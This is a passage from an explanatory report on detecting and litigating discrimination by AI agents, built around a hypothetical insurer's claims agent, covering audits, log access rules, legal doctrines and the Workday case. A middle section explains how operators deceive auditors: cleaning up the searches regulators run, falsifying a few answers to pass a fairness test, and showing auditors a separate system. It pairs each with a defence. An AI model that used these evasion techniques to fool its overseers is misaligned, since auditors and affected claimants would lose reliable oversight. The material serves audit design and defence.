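To study what happens once a suspicion reaches a court or regulator, Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and public websites for American civil actions alleging discrimination by an algorithm. They found 15, brought between 2001 and 2024. They involve software such as tenant screening, credit scoring and advertising systems, not agents that handle a whole case. At least six had settled by May 2025. The list is incomplete because many state courts and agencies don't publish searchable records.

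The investigators had very different evidence. In the Apple Card inquiry, the regulator could analyse the bank's lending decisions. The plaintiffs suing Navy Federal Credit Union over mortgages could cite research based on public data, because US law makes mortgage lenders report their decisions. In its complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the Federal Trade Commission could count the alerts from a facial recognition system, which had produced over 900 in five days for one image of a suspect.

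The methods were mostly the group comparisons and regressions described earlier. Plaintiffs in such cases also use matched profiles, look for variables that stand in for race, and check whether a model makes more errors for one group. All these methods work better with complete records.

Agencies can subpoena records, and plaintiffs can obtain them through discovery in a lawsuit. But Chien and colleagues found that companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, because they kept poor records or are withholding some. People may not know that an algorithm made a decision about them, and so have no reason to sue. Academic fairness methods usually assume the analyst has all the data, so investigators lack established ways to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and logs. Nobody has worked out the minimum set of records such an investigation needs.

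Investigators also struggle to trace bias that passes from one system to another. A credit score can feed into decisions about jobs, housing and insurance, and any bias in the score carries into those decisions. If the insurer's agent uses another company's fraud score to help decide whom to ask for documents, its logs may show only the score, so the auditor would need records from both companies.

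### When the operator recognises the audit

An operator that can recognize an auditor's requests can treat them better without changing how it treats everyone else's. Something close to this happened with Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Carrier Management (2025) published a Reuters investigation, based on internal documents, into how Meta dealt with Japanese regulators who were searching the library for scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, repeatedly ran those searches, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. In one week near the end of this effort, they found fewer than 100 such advertisements, and none in the last four days.

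Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, since it removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals did protect some users, but cleaner results for those searches gave the regulators little information about scams that used other words.

Manipulating a statistical audit can take very little effort. Suppose an operator's true gap between two groups is $d$, the auditor tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$, and the smaller group in the test has $n_{\min}$ members. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that the number of answers the operator must falsify is at least

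$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}.$$

With 200 people in each group, reducing the apparent gap by one percentage point takes two false answers. If the auditor tolerates a 5-point gap, the insurer could hide its 15-point gap by changing 20 of the 400 answers.

The auditor can defend against this by including claims for which it already knows how the agent treats real customers. If it includes 20 that the insurer can't recognise, it has a 64% chance of catching the insurer if the insurer changes 20 answers at random, but only about a 10% chance if the insurer changes two.

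The auditor has to keep these known answers secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that an operator who knows exactly what the auditor would accept as honest can always find answers that look both honest and fair. A regulator that checks an insurer against a public dataset therefore gains little protection from such answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the operator first answer a much larger set of questions and commit to those answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them using a cryptographic method that hides its selection from the operator. If the insurer has to answer 4,000 claims instead of 400, it must change about 200 answers to bring the gap across the whole set down to 5 points. Changing more answers puts a greater burden on the operator and gives the auditor more chances to catch it.

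An operator may show auditors a different system from the one its customers use. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor who relies only on an interface run by the operator can't detect a manipulation that makes the answers fair enough to pass. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the operator can falsify those answers too. The auditor needs a second source of data that the operator doesn't control.

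That source can be imperfect. In one experiment on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names, which it did with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, it detected manipulation 70% of the time.

For the insurer, the second source could be letters donated by real claimants. The auditor would run the same files through the test copy of the agent and count the mismatches. Suppose an accurate copy's answers would differ from the real letters 6% of the time because the agent is partly random. In 127 comparisons, the auditor would expect about eight mismatches from an honest insurer and about 19 from one that had altered a tenth of the answers. The auditor must work out the 6% independently, because an insurer that supplied the figure could inflate it to hide its manipulation.

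Secret cross-checks can therefore expose an operator that falsifies many answers, but they will probably miss one that needs to change only two. The results also concern models that give one yes-or-no answer per query. An agent acts over weeks, so an audit that stops after the first letter would miss an agent that treats people well at first and pressures them later.

### Who has a right to the logs?

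Few current rules would give an outsider the logs of the insurer's agent. The strongest right of access for researchers is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. The largest of these must pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

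These duties apply only to services with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) puts the number of such services at about 25. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year is far too small to qualify, and it isn't an online platform. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026) announced that ChatGPT had been added to these services as a search engine. This could help researchers who study how ChatGPT treats its users, but the duties probably don't extend to agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

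Researchers with a right to data may not get the kind they need. The Digital Services Act never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, anonymous and predefined datasets. A monthly count of messages, for example, wouldn't show whether the same person had refused nine times. The companies also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

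The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators, but not researchers, access to logs. High-risk systems under the Act must record events automatically, companies must keep the logs for at least six months, and national authorities can demand to see them. The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims, so the insurer's agent would probably fall outside it.

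The log rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until as late as December 2027. A regulator would need to check which date is in force before relying on them. As Dai and colleagues point out, the Act also lets individuals report harm, and a pooled test could use those complaints.

Even a regulator with full powers has to know what to ask for. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) found little agreement about what an inspector of online platforms should examine. To detect aggregate harm, a regulator would do best to request complete case histories, including abandoned cases, with dates and the agent version that handled each one. Six months of these histories would be enough to find a 6-point gap in the insurer's second requests. Finding a 2-point gap would take more than two years of histories,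 and by then a company that kept only the legal minimum would have deleted most of the evidence.

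## When does a pattern of permitted actions count as wrongdoing?

A pattern of permitted actions counts as wrongdoing when a law applies to the pattern as a whole. Most such laws require something more, such as a bad purpose, a serious effect or the lack of a good reason. An alarm or an audit can therefore show that the insurer's agent treats two groups unequally without settling whether the insurer has broken the law. Judges developed the main doctrines for people and companies, and have barely begun to apply them to AI agents.

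### What the law adds to lawful acts

Some laws also require proof of a purpose. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting up a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a casino to pay a debt and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress soon removed that requirement, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to evade the report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop takes in is not guilty of structuring.

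Harassment law is usually based on repetition and its effect. In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a "course of conduct", meaning conduct on at least two occasions, that amounts to harassment. The Act applies if the person responsible knew or ought to have known that the conduct was harassment, so a victim need not prove a bad purpose.

*Ferguson v British Gas* (2009) applied this law to automated letters. After Lisa Ferguson switched gas suppliers, British Gas kept sending her bills and threatening to cut her off, sue her and report her to credit agencies. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal let her claim continue, reasoning that people program the computer and that the company was responsible for its system. Ferguson owed nothing, so an action check with access to her account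 could have stopped every letter. But the court's reasoning about responsibility seems to apply to valid letters too.

US employment law also recognizes that minor acts can be serious when taken together. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court distinguished separate events, such as a dismissal, from a hostile work environment, which builds up over time. Years of insults may be grounds for a lawsuit even if each insult is too minor to sue over. If at least one of the acts falls within the deadline for filing a complaint, a court can also consider the earlier ones. A company that deletes its agent's logs after six months might therefore lack most of the evidence for such a claim.

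In a pattern-or-practice case, the government has to prove that discrimination was a company's "standard operating procedure", not isolated incidents. The phrase comes from *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case against a trucking company. Black and Spanish-surnamed workers made up 9% of its employees but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers. The government supported these figures with more than 40 individual examples of discrimination. Once it had proved the pattern, courts would presume that each rejected applicant was a victim unless the company showed otherwise.

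Antitrust law lets a court weigh the parts of a scheme together. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), a dealer in the metal vanadium alleged that larger firms had used several methods to drive it out of business. An appeals court considered each allegation separately and found each one too weak. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, objecting to "wiping the slate clean" after examining each one.

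However, a combination of lawful acts is not always unlawful. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that a telephone company charged them a high wholesale price while selling its own service cheaply, which left them no room for profit. The Supreme Court found no antitrust duty to sell to these rivals and no valid claim that the retail price was predatory. It held that the two invalid claims could not be combined into a valid one.

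### Proof when nobody intended the pattern

Some of these elements are much easier to prove than others when an AI agent produced the pattern.

| Doctrine | What the law adds | What could prove it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring | A purpose of evading the report | The operator's instructions, or possibly the agent's written reasoning |
| Harassment | Repetition that a reasonable person would recognise as harassment | One complete case file |
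| Hostile work environment | Cumulative severity, connected with a trait such as race or sex | Years of messages, and a comparison with how the agent treats other people |
| Pattern or practice | Discrimination as standard procedure | Group rates, though they may not prove intent |
| Antitrust scheme | The combined effect on competition | Prices and sales across the market |

Harassment is the easiest to establish, because the case file contains the letters and the legal test is what the company ought to have known. An antitrust conspiracy is harder to establish than the table suggests, because it also requires an agreement. Selling agents that keep prices high by watching one another, without exchanging messages, may not have made an agreement.

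*Teamsters* requires intentional discrimination, so it may not cover the insurer's unequal second requests. A court can infer intent from a large gap between groups because people who treat groups equally seldom produce one by accident. That inference is weaker for an agent trained to reduce payouts, which can produce a gap that nobody wanted. A failed name test would be better evidence, though a court would still have to decide whether to treat it as the insurer's intent.

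The alarm can change the insurer's legal position. Before it goes off, the insurer may honestly not know about the gap. Afterwards it does, and "ought to have known" becomes easy to prove. But knowing about the gap is not the same as having a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that test, an insurer that keeps a policy because it is profitable, despite the gap, might not have a discriminatory purpose.

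### The dispute over disparate impact

Disparate-impact law doesn't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The employer could not show that these requirements were related to job performance. Unequal effects alone don't make an employer liable, because it can defend a requirement by showing that it is a business necessity.

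In April 2026, the US government abandoned the doctrine in Regulation B, its main credit regulation. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test". One of its examples was a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. A lender could defend the minimum by showing that it helped to predict who would repay.

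The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not recognise it. The change took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit law. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. Employment law, for example, refers to practices that "adversely affect" a worker. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB found nothing in it about effects.

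The regulator also had practical concerns. To keep the figures even, lenders might consider race when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent. They might also avoid cheaper or newer methods because they couldn't predict the effect on each group. The regulator mentioned doubts about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional but did not rule on them.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many critics argued that the Act's text allows the test and that courts and agencies had long read it that way. They could also point to a 1976 Senate committee report stating that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB replied that legislative history can't supply what the text lacks. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the rule as a break with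 50 years of consistent authority and part of a government-wide campaign that began with a presidential order in April 2025.

Supporters pointed out that intentional discrimination is still illegal, including deliberately using a stand-in for race. Opponents replied that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI systems. The opponents seem to have the better argument here. A lender's agent could find a stand-in for race while pursuing a target, without anyone intending it to, and a ban on intentional discrimination might not cover that.

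Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the regulator's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. One industry commenter who wanted the old text removed still opposed adding the new statement, because courts decide what a statute means. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, which could make lawsuits over past conduct difficult even if a court later rejects the rule.

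The rule doesn't apply to home insurance claims. The State Farm homeowners are suing under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court's 2015 decision covers. State law can also preserve the test, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives New Jersey as an example. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. A company operating nationally may therefore have to keep measuring gaps between groups even if federal agencies have stopped asking about them.

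### Are algorithms easier to hold to account?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decisions it was made for. A plaintiff has to identify a particular practice that causes the gap between groups. This is hard when thousands of managers use their own judgment, but a model is a single process that an analyst can rerun with different inputs. A plaintiff can also test a less harmful alternative, for example by removing one of the model's inputs and measuring the difference. If the company can't explain how its model works, it will have more trouble showing that the model is necessary.

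Kim and Eisler think few such cases have succeeded because the people affected lack information. They would let testers sue after submitting invented applications, require companies to report outcomes by group, and give regulators a right to totals without the underlying code. They cite a rule that already requires large US employers to report the race and sex of their workforce.

Their argument applies less well to the insurer's agent than to software that scores a form. They say that algorithms are consistent and their outputs reproducible, and that language models, although partly random, have stable averages. But an agent's third letter depends on how the claimant answered the first two, so an analyst can't reproduce a claim without also simulating the claimant. An upgrade can also change the averages. The analyst could still rerun the agent's first decision on thousands of old files,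 which nobody could do with a human adjuster.

A Justice Department legal opinion of June 2026 indicated that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, as Kim and Eisler acknowledge, though a later administration could reverse it. They argue that sceptics should be more comfortable with cases about algorithms, because these use measurable results to expose hidden discrimination without second-guessing anyone's judgment. That doesn't fully answer the CFPB's worry about lenders that manage their numbers, because the precise measurement that makes a gap easier to find also makes it easier to close by treating everyone worse.

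### One model, thousands of claimants

Few people would sue over a single unnecessary estimate from a contractor, because a lawyer would cost far more than they could win. A group lawsuit solves this problem by combining many small claims, but the members must have enough in common. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a group because local managers had made the decisions and nothing connected their reasons.

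If one model had made all those decisions, the women would have had a much stronger argument, because they could have tested that model once and used the result in everyone's case. But an AI agent can write a different letter to each person, where an older system might have sent a standard form. A court may then have to read every exchange to decide a claim about misleading or high-pressure letters.

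The insurer's claimants would face both effects. The second requests all come from one agent with one payout target, and the gap between 30% and 45% applies to the whole group. The creeping offers are more individual, since each claimant received different figures and accepted for different reasons. A group could more easily make its case by challenging the target the insurer set for every claim instead of the letters that followed from it.

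The leading test of these ideas is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications, not an agent that handles a whole case. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Kim and Eisler, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them, once in less than an hour. Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

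In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group. She found that Workday's sorting and ranking amounted to a unified policy, and that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Workday then argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Judge Lin let the claim continue, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

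More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- The case involves three separate features, which two companies built and which each employer switches on and configures for itself.
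- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over in the case do not include it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument doesn't show whether older applicants fail more often than younger ones where the software is on, because most applications fail at both sets of employers. Answering that requires applicants' ages, which the expert didn't have. Workday's argument about separate features is stronger, because if employers can configure the software in many different ways, the case starts to resemble *Wal-Mart* again. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

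### What should follow an alarm

An operator can't wait years for a court to decide whether an alarm indicates wrongdoing. Suppose the insurer's monitor shows that second requests on large claims have risen from 20% to 60%, and that the number of people who give up after receiving one has risen from 20 to 60 a year. The insurer should first protect the evidence by exempting the logs from routine deletion and recording which version of the agent handled each claim.

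It should then look for innocent causes, which often produce different patterns. If a storm led to many inflated estimates, the rise should be concentrated in the damaged area and should fade. If staff changed how they record abandoned claims, the figures should jump on the day of the change, for small claims as well as large ones. If the payout target caused the rise, it should persist and be greatest where the insurer has the most to save.

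If no innocent cause explains the pattern, a randomised test could show whether returning to the old practice would help. The insurer would keep the current practice for half of its large claims and go back to the 20% rate for the other half. But detecting a fall in abandonment from 3% to 1% would require about 770 claims in each half, which would take roughly nine months to collect. During that time, the insurer would be continuing a practice it suspects is harmful, and about 15 more people would give up their claims under it than under the old one.

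It can decide sooner by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. In the earlier example, the extra letters led 40 people to abandon claims worth $8,000 each, or $320,000 in total, and corrected 12 more payments. Suppose each correction saved $3,000, or $36,000 altogether. If a share $v$ of the abandoned money was really owed, going back to the old practice does more good than harm when

$$320{,}000\,v > 320{,}000\,(1-v) + 36{,}000.$$

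The left side is the money claimants would get back. The right side is what the insurer would pay on claims it didn't owe, plus the lost corrections. The inequality holds when $v$ is above about 56%, and an independent adjuster could estimate $v$ from the 60 abandoned files within weeks. The inequality counts a dollar wrongly withheld the same as a dollar wrongly paid. Anyone who thinks $8,000 matters more to a person with a leaking roof than to an insurer would act at a lower $v$.

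Switching off the whole agent would delay honest claims, so the insurer could instead suspend only the second requests that seem to cause the trouble, or pay the undisputed part of a claim while it waits for the document. It should then test a redesigned letter against this interim practice rather than the original one, so that the test doesn't prolong the harm.

The insurer can easily compensate claimants who gave up, because it knows who they are and can invite them all to reopen their claims. Compensating claimants for discrimination is harder, because nobody can tell which 300 of the 900 second requests were excess.

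| Who receives money | Total paid | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | The insurer bears none of the cost |
| All 900, in full | $135,000 | It pays three times the excess cost |
| All 900, one third each | $45,000 | Nobody gets full compensation, and 600 people receive money for letters they would have got anyway |

The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed shared payments of this kind for people exposed to toxic products, where statistics can show that a chemical caused some of a town's cancers but not which ones. Courts have been reluctant to adopt the idea. The presumption from *Teamsters* might not help the 900 claimants, because the insurer could rebut it in each case by pointing to the document that really was missing. Shared payments would at least make the insurer pay for the gap.

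### Are effects enough?

One argument for acting on effects alone is that claimants lose the same money whether a manager planned the obstruction or it emerged unplanned from an agent's behaviour. Requiring intent may also reward ignorance, because an insurer that never compares its rates can truthfully deny knowing about a gap, while one that checks creates evidence against itself. And an AI agent may have no purpose that a court could recognise, so requiring one could leave the law unable to address some of the largest patterns.

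The case for requiring more than a gap is that some gaps have legitimate causes, such as more complex claims in one group, and others arise by chance. If every gap brought a penalty, companies would have a strong reason to adjust the figures instead of improving the service. They would also struggle to know in advance what the law allowed, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *linkLine*.

These arguments partly concern different responses to a gap. The worry about unfair penalties is a good reason not to fine an insurer for an unexplained gap, but a poor reason not to investigate one, since a needless investigation does much less harm than a wrongful conviction. Changing the policy should require some evidence that the change would help, and compensation should require that the insurer has no adequate justification for the gap. Punishment should normally require fault, but proving fault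 need not involve proving the agent's intent. A law could treat a failure to measure as a fault in itself, so that insurers would no longer benefit from ignorance. It could also punish an insurer that learned of the harm, found a workable alternative and kept the old policy because it was cheaper.
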